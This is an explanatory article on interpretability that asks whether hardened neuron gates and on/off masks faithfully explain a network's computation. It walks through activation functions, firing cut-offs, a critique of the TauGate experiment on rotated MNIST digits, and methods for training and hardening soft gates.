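# Reading neural networks through hardened gates: do on/off neuron masks explain a computation?

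## Gates, firing neurons and what a mask is meant to explain

A neural network is a large calculation made up of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function, called its activation function. The total is called the neuron's pre-activation, or z for short. Neurons come in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the final outputs are close to the right ones.

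Anyone with a copy of a trained network can look up its weights, but a toy network has thousands of them and a useful one has billions, so researchers look for shorter descriptions. One of the simplest is a list of the neurons that took part in producing an answer. Some networks learn an on/off switch, or gate, for every neuron, which makes such a list easy to print, but it is less obvious what the list explains.

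### An ordinary ReLU neuron already has a gate

A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, write it as a product:

ReLU(z) = z × 1(z > 0)

The second factor equals 1 when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so it acts as an on/off gate on z. Bengio, Léonard and Courville (2013) describe the function the same way in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation*, as a non-linear "gater" times a linear "expert". Every ReLU network therefore gives a list of on and off neurons for each input, with no extra training. Learned gates are an advance in explanation only if they offer something beyond that list.

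Hendrycks and Gimpel's function, GELU, replaces the abrupt step with a smooth curve. It multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve falls below z.

| z | Φ(z) | GELU output | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.001 | −0.004 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 0.227 | −0.17 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.691 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 1.95 | 2 |

*A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026) relates ReLU to GELU through a neuron that passes on its input z only if z clears a threshold. Fixing the threshold at zero gives ReLU. Drawing the threshold at random from the bell curve and averaging the results gives GELU. Drawing it from the logistic curve, which is slightly different, gives SiLU, z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A GELU or SiLU neuron therefore behaves like an average of many hard gates, and that average is almost never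 exactly zero.

Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic activations*, trained language models with 1.5 billion parameters and found that 94.8% of the activation function's outputs were exactly zero with ReLU, compared with 0.0002% with SiLU.

Most current language models use SiLU. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted design is SwiGLU, in which a neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, applies SiLU to one of them, and multiplies the result by the other. Engineers call the SiLU factor the gate, but its value isn't confined to the range between 0 and 1. It can be 5 or −0.2, for example. A neuron with a large gate value can also output almost nothing if the other factor is small.

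### "Firing" needs a cut-off

For neurons like these, "the neuron fired" means that its output passed a chosen cut-off. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, studied GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and counted a neuron as firing when its GELU output exceeded 0.1. Seven neurons in the last layer fired for most tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). On the same text, those seven fired an average of 79.2% of the time with the cut-off at 0.01 but only 23.4% with it at 1.0, so whether they were "usually on" depended on the cut-off.

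An eighth neuron, number 2123, tended to fire when the seven were silent. This pattern, the one that interested Balogh, held at all five cut-offs in the study. A relation between neurons can evidently depend less on the choice of cut-off than a count of how many are on does.

Other analysts pick the cut-off by a rule. *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models* (2026) describes and tries to improve on CATS, a method that runs up to 500 training examples through the model and sets the cut-off at a chosen percentile of the resulting values. The analyst therefore decides in advance what share of these values, say half, will count as off. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, use a rule that adapts to each input. They keep the largest outputs,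 ignoring sign, until these make up a chosen share of the total. If five neurons output 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4 and the share is 80%, the rule keeps the 5 and the 3. They then look for the highest proportion of zeros at which the model retains at least 99% of its accuracy. This seems a better way to choose, since it ties the cut-off to the model's performance, but that proportion varied a good deal between test tasks.

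### Soft gates, hard gates and masks

A learned gate is an extra multiplier on a neuron's output. A soft gate can take any value between 0 and 1, so a gate of 0.8 lets four-fifths of the output through. A hard gate is either 0 or 1. Training usually uses soft gates because it works by small adjustments, and a hard gate can't change by a small amount. The gates can be hardened afterwards, for instance by setting every gate above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. The resulting list, such as (1, 0, 0, 1) for four neurons, is the mask. It no longer shows whether a gate set to 1 was originally 0.51 or 0.99.

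Researchers first wanted gates to be exactly 0 to save computation. If a gate is 0, the computer can skip that neuron. Running only the parts of a network needed for a given input is known as conditional computation. Bengio and colleagues tried it in 2013 on images of handwritten digits. Their network had 2,000 hidden neurons, and a side network that needed less computation set a gate for each one. A penalty kept each gate open for about 10% of inputs, so only about 200 neurons had to run for any one image. At test time, a cut-off of 0.5 gave the wrong proportion of zeros, so they tuned the cut-off until 10% of the gates were open. The number of open gates was therefore their choice. A short mask in other work may also reflect a chosen target rather than how few neurons the network needs.

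The best-known form of conditional computation today is the mixture of experts, which switches whole blocks of neurons on or off. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) describes layers with up to thousands of small networks, called "experts", and a gating network that picks a few of them for each input. DeepSeek (2026) built its V4-Pro language model this way, with 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters active at a time.

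A mask can also be specific to an input, to a task or to the whole network. A ReLU network has a new mask for each input, and so does a mixture of experts. In the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, each layer picks 8 of its 128 experts separately for each token (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *When Are Experts Misrouted?*). A task mask keeps the same neurons on for every input until the task changes. A mask for the whole network is permanent, as when an engineer deletes neurons. Training sometimes produces a permanent mask without any deletion. In the ReLU model that Lomeli and colleagues trained, a large fraction of the neurons had incoming weights close to zero and were useless for every input. Such neurons are usually called dead neurons.

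Each kind of mask can explain only certain things. A mask for one image might help explain why the network classified that image as a 7. A mask for the whole digit-reading task can't explain this, because the same mask applies to 7s and 1s. A mask for the whole network can at most show which neurons are dispensable.

A mask that depends on the input can easily be mistaken for one that describes the whole task. *Dopamine* (Ghasemlou, 2026) presents a method that learns a firing threshold for each neuron, with one set of thresholds per task, and describes the result as a "task-specific subnetwork". But the hard gate opens when the neuron's pre-activation exceeds its threshold, and the pre-activation depends on the input, so the mask can change from one input to the next while the thresholds stay fixed. To get one list of neurons for the task, someone would have to combine the lists for many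 inputs and choose another cut-off to decide, for example, whether a neuron that is on for 30% of the images belongs on the list.

### Three neurons that are all on

A tiny example shows how much a mask leaves out. Take a network with two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output. Neuron A adds the two inputs. Neuron B copies the first input. Neuron C adds the first input to twice the second. The output is a bias of 1, plus each neuron's value times its outgoing weight. With inputs 2 and 1:

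| Neuron | z | Mask | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | +4 |
| C | 4 | 1 | −1 | −4 |

The mask is (1, 1, 1), and the output is 1, the same as it would be with all three neurons off. Neuron A fires but contributes nothing, because its outgoing weight is zero. B and C both contribute, but their contributions cancel.

It is not obvious whether B is part of the explanation for this output. The output is 1 with B and C both on, −3 with only B switched off, 5 with only C switched off, and 1 again with both switched off. The mask does not show that each matters a lot when the other is on, or that switching off both makes no difference.

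If the inputs change to 4 and −1, all three neurons still fire, so the mask is the same. But B now contributes 8 and C contributes −2, and the output is 7, which is quite different from the output for the previous inputs.

GELU also has the reverse problem that a neuron can count as off and still contribute. At z = −0.75, a GELU neuron outputs −0.17, which is below Balogh's cut-off of 0.1. With an outgoing weight of −10, it would add 1.7 to the output.

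Something like this happens in real networks too. When all seven of the usual neurons in GPT-2 Small's last layer fire, the layer's output has an average size of 70, against 194 when none of them fire. Balogh reads this as the contributions of the layer's 3,072 neurons roughly cancelling. Whether a mask is good enough depends on what one wants to predict. In Balogh's test with eight neurons, on/off values predicted whether a token needs the layer's non-linear processing as well as the full values did (79.2% accuracy against 78.8%), but they were much worse at predicting the size of the layer's output, accounting for 22% of the variation against 36%.

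### The claim, and what would have to be true

Ghasemlou writes that a hard gate makes "which units fired" directly inspectable. This is literally true, since anyone can print the list of units that fired. The more interesting claim to judge is that this list is a readable account of how the network works.

To explain a computation, the list of neurons has to be faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the better-looking explanations accompany correct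 answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

They also warn against trusting a model because its designers built it to be interpretable. "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise", they write, and a network with built-in gates is the sort of case they have in mind. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong somewhere, and they would rather measure how faithful it is, and for which models and inputs, than label it faithful or unfaithful.

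For a hard mask, the claim breaks down into five conditions, and each can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

1. The hardened network behaves like the trained one.
2. The mask differs between the cases to be explained.
3. The neurons that are on are the ones the network uses.
4. The mask reflects the network and not the search that found it.
5. Someone can describe what the neurons do.

Hardening changes the network, and if it also changes the answers, the mask describes a different network from the one being studied. SiLU shows how large the change can be. Its formula, z × σ(z), contains a soft gate, σ(z), and hardening that gate at 0.5 gives exactly ReLU. Lomeli and colleagues trained a model that used SiLU for positive z and switched at random between SiLU and ReLU for negative z. Its prediction error on new text was 2.143. When they used ReLU everywhere, the error rose to 2.530, an increase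 about ten times as large as the difference between models trained from scratch with SiLU and with ReLU. A run that switched to ReLU for the last 5% of training avoided this increase, ending at 2.144, but its weights had adapted to the hard gates, so a mask from that run describes the adapted network.

Masks can explain a difference between two networks only if the masks differ too. Ghasemlou tuned one copy of a small network to upright digits and another to digits rotated by 45 degrees. In every run, the two copies had identical masks in the first hidden layer, so those masks can't explain how the copies differ.

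Neuron A already shows that firing and being used are different things. Neuron 2123 in GPT-2 Small is a more surprising case. When Balogh set its output to zero, the model's performance changed by less than 0.1%, even though its firing pattern makes it look like the switch for the whole layer. It fires for 94.7% of the tokens at which none of the seven usual neurons fire and for 0.5% of those at which all seven do. In mixtures of experts, the chosen experts do produce the layer's output, but Yoon and colleagues found that on the tokens where Qwen3-30B-A3B's predictions were least confident, the model's own choice was the best of 33 combinations they tried only 0.8% of the time. So a mask doesn't show that the parts in it were the right ones for the job.

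The search is worrying partly because twenty neurons allow about a million masks, and a procedure that tries enough of them may well find one that works even in a network that has learned nothing. The natural check is to repeat the analysis on such a network, as Balogh did with an untrained copy of GPT-2 Small. The link between neuron 2123 and the other seven disappeared, which is decent evidence that training created it.

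Description is the condition that makes a mask readable. Balogh gave some of the seven neurons labels such as "general punctuation" and "subordinate clauses" after looking at the tokens that made them fire most, but notes that nobody has independently validated these labels. Without accurate labels, a mask that met the other four conditions would still be a list of index numbers, such as 2, 2361 and 2460.

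## Learned firing thresholds on rotated digits

TauGate, the method in Ghasemlou's February 2026 paper, adapts a trained network to a new task without changing its weights. Engineers often want this because storing a full set of new weights for every task takes a lot of memory. For each neuron, TauGate learns only a threshold, which controls when the neuron takes part, and a gain, which scales its output. The method was inspired by brain chemicals such as dopamine, which can change how readily neurons fire without rewiring the brain, but Ghasemlou doesn't claim it is biologically realistic.

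The experiment is small and tests the thresholds and gains separately, so its results show whether the mask contributed to the improvement in accuracy.

### Two numbers per neuron

A TauGate neuron computes its pre-activation z from the original weights, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a gain γ and a soft gate g:

output = γ × ReLU(z) × g, where g = σ(s(z − τ))

Here τ is the threshold and σ is the same S-shaped function as in SiLU. The gate is 0.5 when z equals τ and approaches 1 as z rises above τ. The number s, which is the same for every neuron, sets how steeply the gate opens. Training adjusts only τ and γ.

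After training, one can replace the soft gate with the hard gate 1(z > τ). The table shows the effect on a neuron with a gain of 1, a threshold of 0.5 and s = 5.

| z | ReLU(z) | Soft gate | Output with soft gate | Output with hard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

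Hardening barely affects neurons far from their thresholds, but it raises the output at z = 0.6 by about 60%. The hardening gap therefore depends on how many neurons are near their thresholds and how much those neurons matter.

Ghasemlou also describes an optional penalty that pushes gates to close. The penalty is the sum of each layer's average gate value, multiplied by a constant λ. One weakness is that it depends on gate values rather than neuron outputs. With s = 5 and τ = 0, a neuron at z = −0.1 has a gate of 0.38, which adds to the penalty even though ReLU already sets the neuron's output to zero. Training can therefore lower the penalty by closing gates that have no effect on the answer. The paper gives no values for λ or s.

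### The experiment

Ghasemlou trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Training used an equal mix of upright digits and digits rotated by 45 degrees, and lasted two epochs, or passes through the training data. Ghasemlou then froze the weights and adapted the network to rotated digits alone for one more epoch. The whole procedure ran three times with different random seeds.

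Ghasemlou compared TauGate with three established methods. Bias tuning adjusts only the biases. LoRA, a popular way to adapt language models, adds a correction to each table of weights. It builds each correction from two much thinner tables, so there are fewer values to train. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and bias. The accuracies below are averages over the three seeds.

| What the adaptation trains | Numbers trained | Accuracy on upright digits | Accuracy on rotated digits |
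|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen network) | 0 | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Thresholds only | 256 | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Gains only | 256 | 85.0% | 84.9% |
| Thresholds and gains (TauGate) | 512 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Biases | 266 | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| LoRA corrections | 10,448 | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| Everything (full fine-tuning) | 118,282 | 78.3% | 88.7% |

TauGate improved accuracy on rotated digits by 1.7 percentage points, about as large as the spread between seeds (a standard deviation of 1.6 points for the frozen network and 1.0 for TauGate). Some of this spread probably comes from differences between the three starting networks, which affect every method. Measuring the improvement within each seed would therefore be a fairer test, but the paper gives only averages.

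A more serious problem is that accuracy on upright digits rose by 1.8 points, although the adaptation used only rotated ones. Full fine-tuning looks much more like specialisation, because it gained 5.4 points on rotated digits and lost 4.9 on upright ones. The most likely explanation for TauGate's result is that the starting network needed more training of almost any kind. An accuracy of 83% is low for MNIST. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, got only 1.43% of upright digits wrong with a ReLU network, though theirs was much larger, with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each.

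### The gains did the work

Training the thresholds alone left accuracy on rotated digits unchanged at 83.3%. Training the gains alone gave 84.9%, and training both gave 85.0%. Ghasemlou acknowledges that the gains account for most of the improvement and suggests that the thresholds mainly provide the "gating semantics".

This is a big concession for anyone hoping to explain the adaptation with the mask. The mask is defined by TauGate's thresholds, which didn't help, and it leaves out the gains that did. If adaptation raises one neuron's gain from 1 to 1.5 and lowers another's to 0.5, the network's answer may change while both neurons stay on in the mask.

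The gains also make TauGate less distinct from methods that change weights. Multiplying a neuron's output by 1.5 has the same effect as multiplying all its outgoing weights by 1.5, so folding the gains into the next layer's weights would produce an ordinary network that gives the same answers. The improvement therefore came from what amounts to a restricted weight change, although Ghasemlou describes TauGate as selecting and rescaling existing computations without rewriting the weights.

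The thresholds may have hardly moved. One epoch in batches of 256 images gives only about 235 updates, and a threshold gets a weak training signal. If τ is 0 and the gain is 1, raising τ slightly changes the neuron's output by at most 0.22 times the change in τ, whatever the value of s. For a neuron with z = 2 and a gate near 1, an equal change in the gain has about nine times that maximum effect.

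Thresholds may work better with longer training and a richer network. In *MIME*, Bhattacharjee, Venkatesha and colleagues (2022) froze the weights of an image network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and trained a set of thresholds for each of three new tasks for ten epochs. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, the network with trained thresholds was 83.57% accurate, close to the 84.25% accuracy of a network with weights trained for that task. The failure of thresholds on rotated digits therefore means that the mask in that experiment can't explain the improvement, but it doesn't show that thresholds are useless in general.

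### A second gate on top of ReLU

TauGate's thresholds face a further difficulty, which would remain however long the training ran. ReLU already contains a hard gate at zero, so a hardened TauGate neuron has two gates:

output = γ × z × 1(z > 0) × 1(z > τ)

Both gates are open only if z is above the higher of the two cut-offs, so this simplifies to:

output = γ × z × 1(z > max(0, τ))

If τ is zero or negative, the higher cut-off is 0 and the output is γ × ReLU(z), so the learned gate removes nothing that ReLU had not already removed. It can also make the list of active neurons less accurate. With τ = −1 and z = −0.5, the hard gate is 1, so the neuron is listed as active even though its output is zero. A list based on ReLU alone would leave it out.

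A hardened threshold has an effect only when τ is positive and z is above 0 but no higher than τ. The gate then silences the neuron. Researchers call the resulting function JumpReLU because its output jumps from zero to τ at the threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) applies it in sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal values in terms of a few features chosen from a long list. Its training procedure learns the logarithm of the threshold, which guarantees that the threshold is positive. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also defines JumpReLU with a positive threshold, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues require positive thresholds. Ghasemlou mentions no such restriction and doesn't report the learned thresholds, so readers can't tell how many of TauGate's 256 gates could have removed anything.

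This redundancy is specific to functions like ReLU that return exactly zero for negative z. In *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating*, Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2026) describe many activation functions using the same kind of gate as TauGate's; the gate is infinitely steep for ReLU and gradual for SiLU. A SiLU neuron at z = −0.75 outputs −0.24, which a hard gate at zero would remove. So even a threshold of zero would change the behaviour of most current language models.

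### Thresholds compared with biases

Bias tuning was slightly more accurate than TauGate on rotated digits and trained about half as many numbers. Both can change the point at which a neuron starts to fire, but lowering a bias also reduces the output of a neuron that is still firing. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains geometrically that in a ReLU neuron, one number sets both the firing point and the point from which the output is measured. If z is 0.6, lowering the bias by 0.5 cuts the output to 0.1, whereas a hard threshold of 0.5 leaves it at 0.6.

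Raising a bias can also switch on a neuron that ReLU had silenced, which TauGate's thresholds can't do. For example, an increase of 0.5 turns a pre-activation of −0.2 into 0.3. A threshold gate multiplies ReLU's output, so an output of zero stays zero. In the first hidden layer, where z depends only on the image and the frozen weights, TauGate can therefore only remove neurons from the set that ReLU leaves active. Ghasemlou describes adaptation as making different subsets of existing features active, and in that layer the new subset can only be a smaller one.

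Ghasemlou argues that TauGate has an advantage over bias tuning because its gate can be hardened. In a ReLU network, though, bias tuning leaves the original hard gate in place, so the list of neurons with positive pre-activations is exact, with no hardening gap. On these results, bias tuning offers the same kind of explanation more efficiently.

A fixed mask may still have the advantage of being shorter. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, trained biases and task masks on the same frozen random weights, in a network with one layer of 10,000 hidden neurons. Learned biases reached 93.4% accuracy on upright MNIST digits and learned masks reached 91.9%. The masks kept an average of 4,527 neurons on. For the bias-trained network, the researchers counted a neuron as on if its output varied enough from image to image,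 and 6,226 neurons passed a cut-off that lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Everything the mask-trained network learned was in its masks, since nothing else in it changed, and the TauGate experiment lacks this kind of evidence.

### Masks for upright and rotated digits

Ghasemlou used the Jaccard index to compare the masks of the two copies adapted to upright and rotated digits. The index is the number of neurons in both masks divided by the number in at least one. If one mask contains neurons 3, 5 and 8 and the other contains 5, 8 and 9, the index is 2/4, or 0.5.

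The masks were identical in the first hidden layer (overlap 1.000). In the second, the overlap averaged 0.833, with a standard deviation of 0.289. Ghasemlou suggests that the two copies share simple features in the early layer and differ in later refinements.

The average and standard deviation are enough to recover the three second-layer results. Let a, b and c be the amounts by which the three overlaps fall short of 1. None can be negative, because an overlap can't exceed 1.

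- The average of 0.833 means that a + b + c is about 0.5.
- The sample standard deviation of 0.289 means that the squared distances from the average add up to 2 × 0.289², or about 0.167.
- Adding 3 × 0.167² to that total converts it into the sum of the squared shortfalls, so a² + b² + c² is about 0.25.
- But (a + b + c)² is also about 0.25, so the cross terms ab, ac and bc must all be about zero.

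At least two of the shortfalls must therefore be about zero, and the overlaps must be about 1, 1 and 0.5. Allowing for rounding in the published figures, the two high values are at least 0.998. Two different lists drawn from 128 neurons can overlap by at most 127/128, or 0.992, so the lists were identical in two of the three seeds, and all the evidence for a difference between the layers comes from the third.

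Even that difference might not come from the thresholds. Before adaptation, the two copies are the same network, so their masks are identical. In the first layer, z is fixed for a given image, so only a threshold change could alter the mask, and no threshold change did. In the second layer, z depends on the first layer's outputs, which the gains rescale, so different gains could produce different masks there even if no threshold had moved.

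These lists also don't use the hard gate. Ghasemlou counted a neuron as on when its soft gate exceeded 0.9. Since σ(x) reaches 0.9 at x = ln 9, or about 2.2, this requires:

z > τ + 2.2/s

z must exceed the threshold by at least 0.44 when s = 5, and by at least 2.2 when s = 1. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.5, the neuron at z = 0.6 is on under the hard gate but off under this rule. Readers can't work out how much the two lists differ without the value of s.

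It is also unclear how long the lists were, or how Ghasemlou combined the gates for many images into one list. If the lists were very short, an overlap of 0.5 could come from a trivial difference, for instance if one copy's list had a single neuron and the other's had that neuron plus one more.

The paper reports that 28% of the adapted network's gate values were above 0.9 on a batch of training images. Ghasemlou takes this as a sign that specialisation concentrates activity in a minority of neurons, but the paper gives no figure from before the adaptation for comparison. ReLU networks often have only a minority of neurons active anyway. Glorot and colleagues note that about half of the hidden outputs are zero when training starts, and their MNIST network, trained with a penalty on activity, ended up with 83.4% zeros.

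### Missing tests and the case for TauGate

Several simple measurements would have made the mask much easier to judge. Ghasemlou does not report:

- the network's accuracy with hardened gates
- what happens when someone switches off the neurons on the list, or restores those left off it
- the share of neurons that were active before adaptation.

The paper's implementation notes describe only the soft gate, so the 85.0% accuracy was presumably measured on the soft network. The mask would then describe a hardened network whose accuracy is unknown. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided this problem by using hard masks when they measured accuracy. Their thresholds also evidently did more than repeat what ReLU does. On CIFAR10, the thresholds silenced 61–69% of neurons, depending on the layer, while ordinary ReLU silenced 45–56% in the normally trained network.

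Filling the gaps should take little computing power, since the original experiment ran on a basic graphics chip built into an Intel processor. Ghasemlou names a script that reproduces the results but doesn't say where to download it. The paper's online record lists one version, dated 12 February 2026, and no link to code. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public copy of the code and no follow-up study.

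Ghasemlou presents the work as a proof of concept and acknowledges many of its limits. Gates can't supply features that the frozen network lacks. Very steep gates are hard to train, and very gradual ones are harder to interpret. It is unclear where the thresholds should go in a large language model, or whether skipping silenced neurons would save any time in practice. The argument for TauGate is that it trains about a twentieth as many parameters as LoRA, avoids full fine-tuning's loss of accuracy on upright digits, and gives each neuron a gate that people can inspect. Bias tuning matches it on the first two points, so the case for TauGate depends mostly on whether the gates are informative.

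Other work gives stronger support to the broader idea that a network can switch tasks while its weights stay fixed. Williams and colleagues gave a network of 32,000 hidden neurons a single set of random weights and trained a separate set of biases for each of seven image tasks, including MNIST. Swapping only the biases switched the task, and on most tasks the network was about as accurate as one of the same size with all its weights trained.

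## Training soft gates and making them hard

Ghasemlou trained soft gates but didn't measure the effect of hardening them. Hardening is necessary to get a usable mask, and how well it works depends largely on earlier choices about what sets each gate and how to train a gate that will end up either on or off.

### What sets the gate

Every gate needs a score, e, that opens it when positive and closes it when negative. The score can come from three places:

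- The neuron's own pre-activation. ReLU uses z itself as the score, and TauGate uses z minus a learned threshold.
- A small gating network, which takes the previous layer's outputs and computes a score for every neuron in the layer.
- One learned number per neuron, which stays the same for every input. A network with several tasks can store a separate set of numbers for each.

*DynamicGate-MLP* (Choi, 2025) describes setting the same gates with either a gating network or learned numbers. For a layer of 128 neurons fed by 128 others, learned numbers add 128 parameters, while a gating network with a single table of weights adds 16,512, as many as the layer itself has.

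Learning the gate values directly gives a task mask, while a gating network can give each input its own mask. However, the gating network is then part of the computation, and the mask shows which neurons that network selected, but not why.

### Sharpening a sigmoid

The simplest soft gate passes the score through the S-shaped function σ:

g = σ(s × e)

Here s is the sharpness. Some researchers write σ(e/T) instead and call T the temperature, so a low temperature means a sharp gate.

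Training adjusts each number according to its gradient, which is the rate at which the network's error changes as that number changes. A score can affect the error only by moving the gate, so its gradient contains this factor:

rate of change of g = s × g × (1 − g)

The table gives the factor for a gradual gate and a sharp one.

| Score e | Gate, s = 1 | Factor, s = 1 | Gate, s = 20 | Factor, s = 20 |
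|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.249 | 0.88 | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.99995 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 1.00000 | 0.00000004 |

At a score of 0.5, the sharp gate learns about 260 times more slowly than the gradual one. A gate's value rises from 0 to 1 as its score goes from very negative to very positive. Sharpening concentrates that rise in a narrow band of scores around zero, and a gate whose score lies outside the band practically stops learning, even if its on/off setting is wrong.

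One remedy is to start with gradual gates and sharpen them during training, which is called annealing. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018) did this in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, where a network learns several image tasks in turn. Each task has its own learned score for every neuron, and the neuron's gate is the sigmoid of that score multiplied by a number s. During each epoch, s rises in equal steps from 1/s_max to s_max, a large number they choose. With s_max = 20, a neuron with a score of 1 has a gate of 0.51 at the start of the epoch and almost exactly 1 at the end. They reset s to 1/s_max at the start of the next epoch, and they test the network with s set to s_max.

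At first the scores hardly moved. Serrà and colleagues traced most of the problem to the sharpening schedule and corrected it by rescaling the gradient:

corrected gradient = gradient × [s_max × σ(e)(1 − σ(e))] / [s × σ(se)(1 − σ(se))]

The bottom of the fraction cancels the sharp gate's factor, and the top replaces it with a gradual gate's factor multiplied by s_max. For a score of 0.5 with s and s_max both at 20, the correction multiplies the gradient by about 5,200, which raises the factor from 0.0009 to 4.7. Training therefore adjusts the score as if the gate were gradual, even though the network computes its answer with a sharp gate.

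This method cut forgetting of earlier tasks by 45–80% compared with existing methods, so the masks protect something useful. They are weaker as explanations, partly because the gates are only nearly hard. With s_max = 20, a score of 0.05 still gives a gate of 0.73. Serrà and colleagues allow such values on purpose, so that tasks can share neurons.

The other weakness comes from the penalty that keeps each task's list short. The penalty doesn't apply to neurons that earlier tasks already use. A later task's mask can therefore include those neurons whether or not the task needs them, so the mask depends on the order in which the network learned the tasks.

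### Hard gates with a borrowed gradient

The straight-through estimator, which Bengio and colleagues described in 2013, separates the two roles of the gate completely. The network computes its answer with a hard gate. A hard gate's true gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so training borrows the gradient of a soft gate instead:

- when computing the answer: g = 1 if p > 0.5, otherwise 0, where p = σ(e/T)
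- when computing the gradient: rate of change of g = p(1 − p)/T

This takes one line of code, which *Switchable Activation Networks* (Ale, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes as (g − stopgrad(p)) + p, where "stopgrad" makes the software treat p as a constant when it computes the gradient. The two p's cancel, so the expression equals the hard gate g, but only the last p affects the gradient.

The borrowed gradient describes a small change, whereas the gate can only make a large one. Suppose a neuron outputs 2, and the network would do best if the neuron contributed 0.8. The gate starts closed, with p = 0.4 and T = 1, and the error is half the squared distance from 0.8. The gradient for the score is then:

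(0 − 0.8) × 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = −0.384

The negative sign means that raising the score should reduce the error. With a step size of 0.5, the score rises for three updates. The neuron's contribution stays at 0 until the third, when the gate opens and the contribution jumps to 2. That is too much, so the next update closes the gate again, and it will keep flipping. Closing the gate gives the smaller error, since 0 is nearer to 0.8 than 2 is, but the final mask depends on when training stops.

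When a gate closes, the weights into and out of its neuron also stop learning. They get no gradient, because changing them would not affect the answer. Choi notes that they start learning again only when the gate reopens. Until then, whether training reopens the gate depends on what the neuron computed before the gate closed.

### Gates with random noise

Another way to train a switch is to make it random. The Gumbel-sigmoid gate adds a fresh random number to the score each time the network runs:

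v = σ((e + n)/T), where n = ln u − ln(1 − u)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1. The name comes from a method for choosing among several options by adding noise from the Gumbel distribution to each option's score and picking the highest. When the only options are on and off, only the difference between the two noise values matters, and that difference is n.

The gate v exceeds 0.5 with probability σ(e), whatever the temperature, so a score of e = 1 puts it above 0.5 in 73% of runs. The temperature T controls how close the gate's values are to 0 or 1. With a score of 0, about 80% of the values fall between 0.1 and 0.9 when T = 1, but only 11% do when T = 0.1.

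The gradient factor is v(1 − v)/T, so the trade-off from the previous table applies here too. At a high temperature the gates are too soft to resemble switches, and at a low one most runs give almost no gradient while a few give a very large one. Hardening adds a further mismatch with training, because a neuron that was on in 73% of runs is now always on. Noise during training may make the network less sensitive to this change.

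A Gumbel-sigmoid gate never reaches exactly 0. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, fixed this with the hard concrete gate. It stretches v so that it can fall slightly outside the range from 0 to 1, then clips it back:

gate = min(1, max(0, v × (b − a) + a)), with a below 0 and b above 1

With a = −0.1 and b = 1.1, a v of 0.05 stretches to −0.04 and becomes 0. A v of 0.5 stays at 0.5, and a v of 0.95 stretches to 1.04 and becomes 1. If T is 2/3 and the score is 0, about 17% of runs give exactly 0, about 17% give exactly 1, and the rest fall in between. As *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains, training adjusts only the score, while T, a and b stay fixed.

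The main benefit is a penalty that approximates what the builder wants to limit, the number of neurons in use. The chance that a gate is not zero has a smooth formula:

chance of being on = σ(e − T × ln(−a/b))

Adding up these chances gives the expected number of open gates, and training can reduce that number directly.

When a gate is clipped to 0 or 1, a small change in its score doesn't affect the answer, so the score gets no gradient from the answer. When the gate isn't clipped, the gradient factor is (b − a) × v(1 − v)/T. With the settings above, a gate with a score of −5 is non-zero in only about 3% of runs. The penalty pushes the score down on every run, so a gate that closes early may never get enough gradient from the answer to reopen.

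The name is also misleading because these gates can still take values between 0 and 1. For testing, researchers usually drop the noise and use σ(e) in place of v. A score below −2.4 then gives exactly 0 and a score above 2.4 gives exactly 1, but a score of −1 gives 0.22. Setting that gate to 1 would make the neuron's output about 4.5 times larger. Keeping the 0.22 and multiplying the neuron's outgoing weights by it is safer. The list of non-zero gates then describes the tested network exactly.

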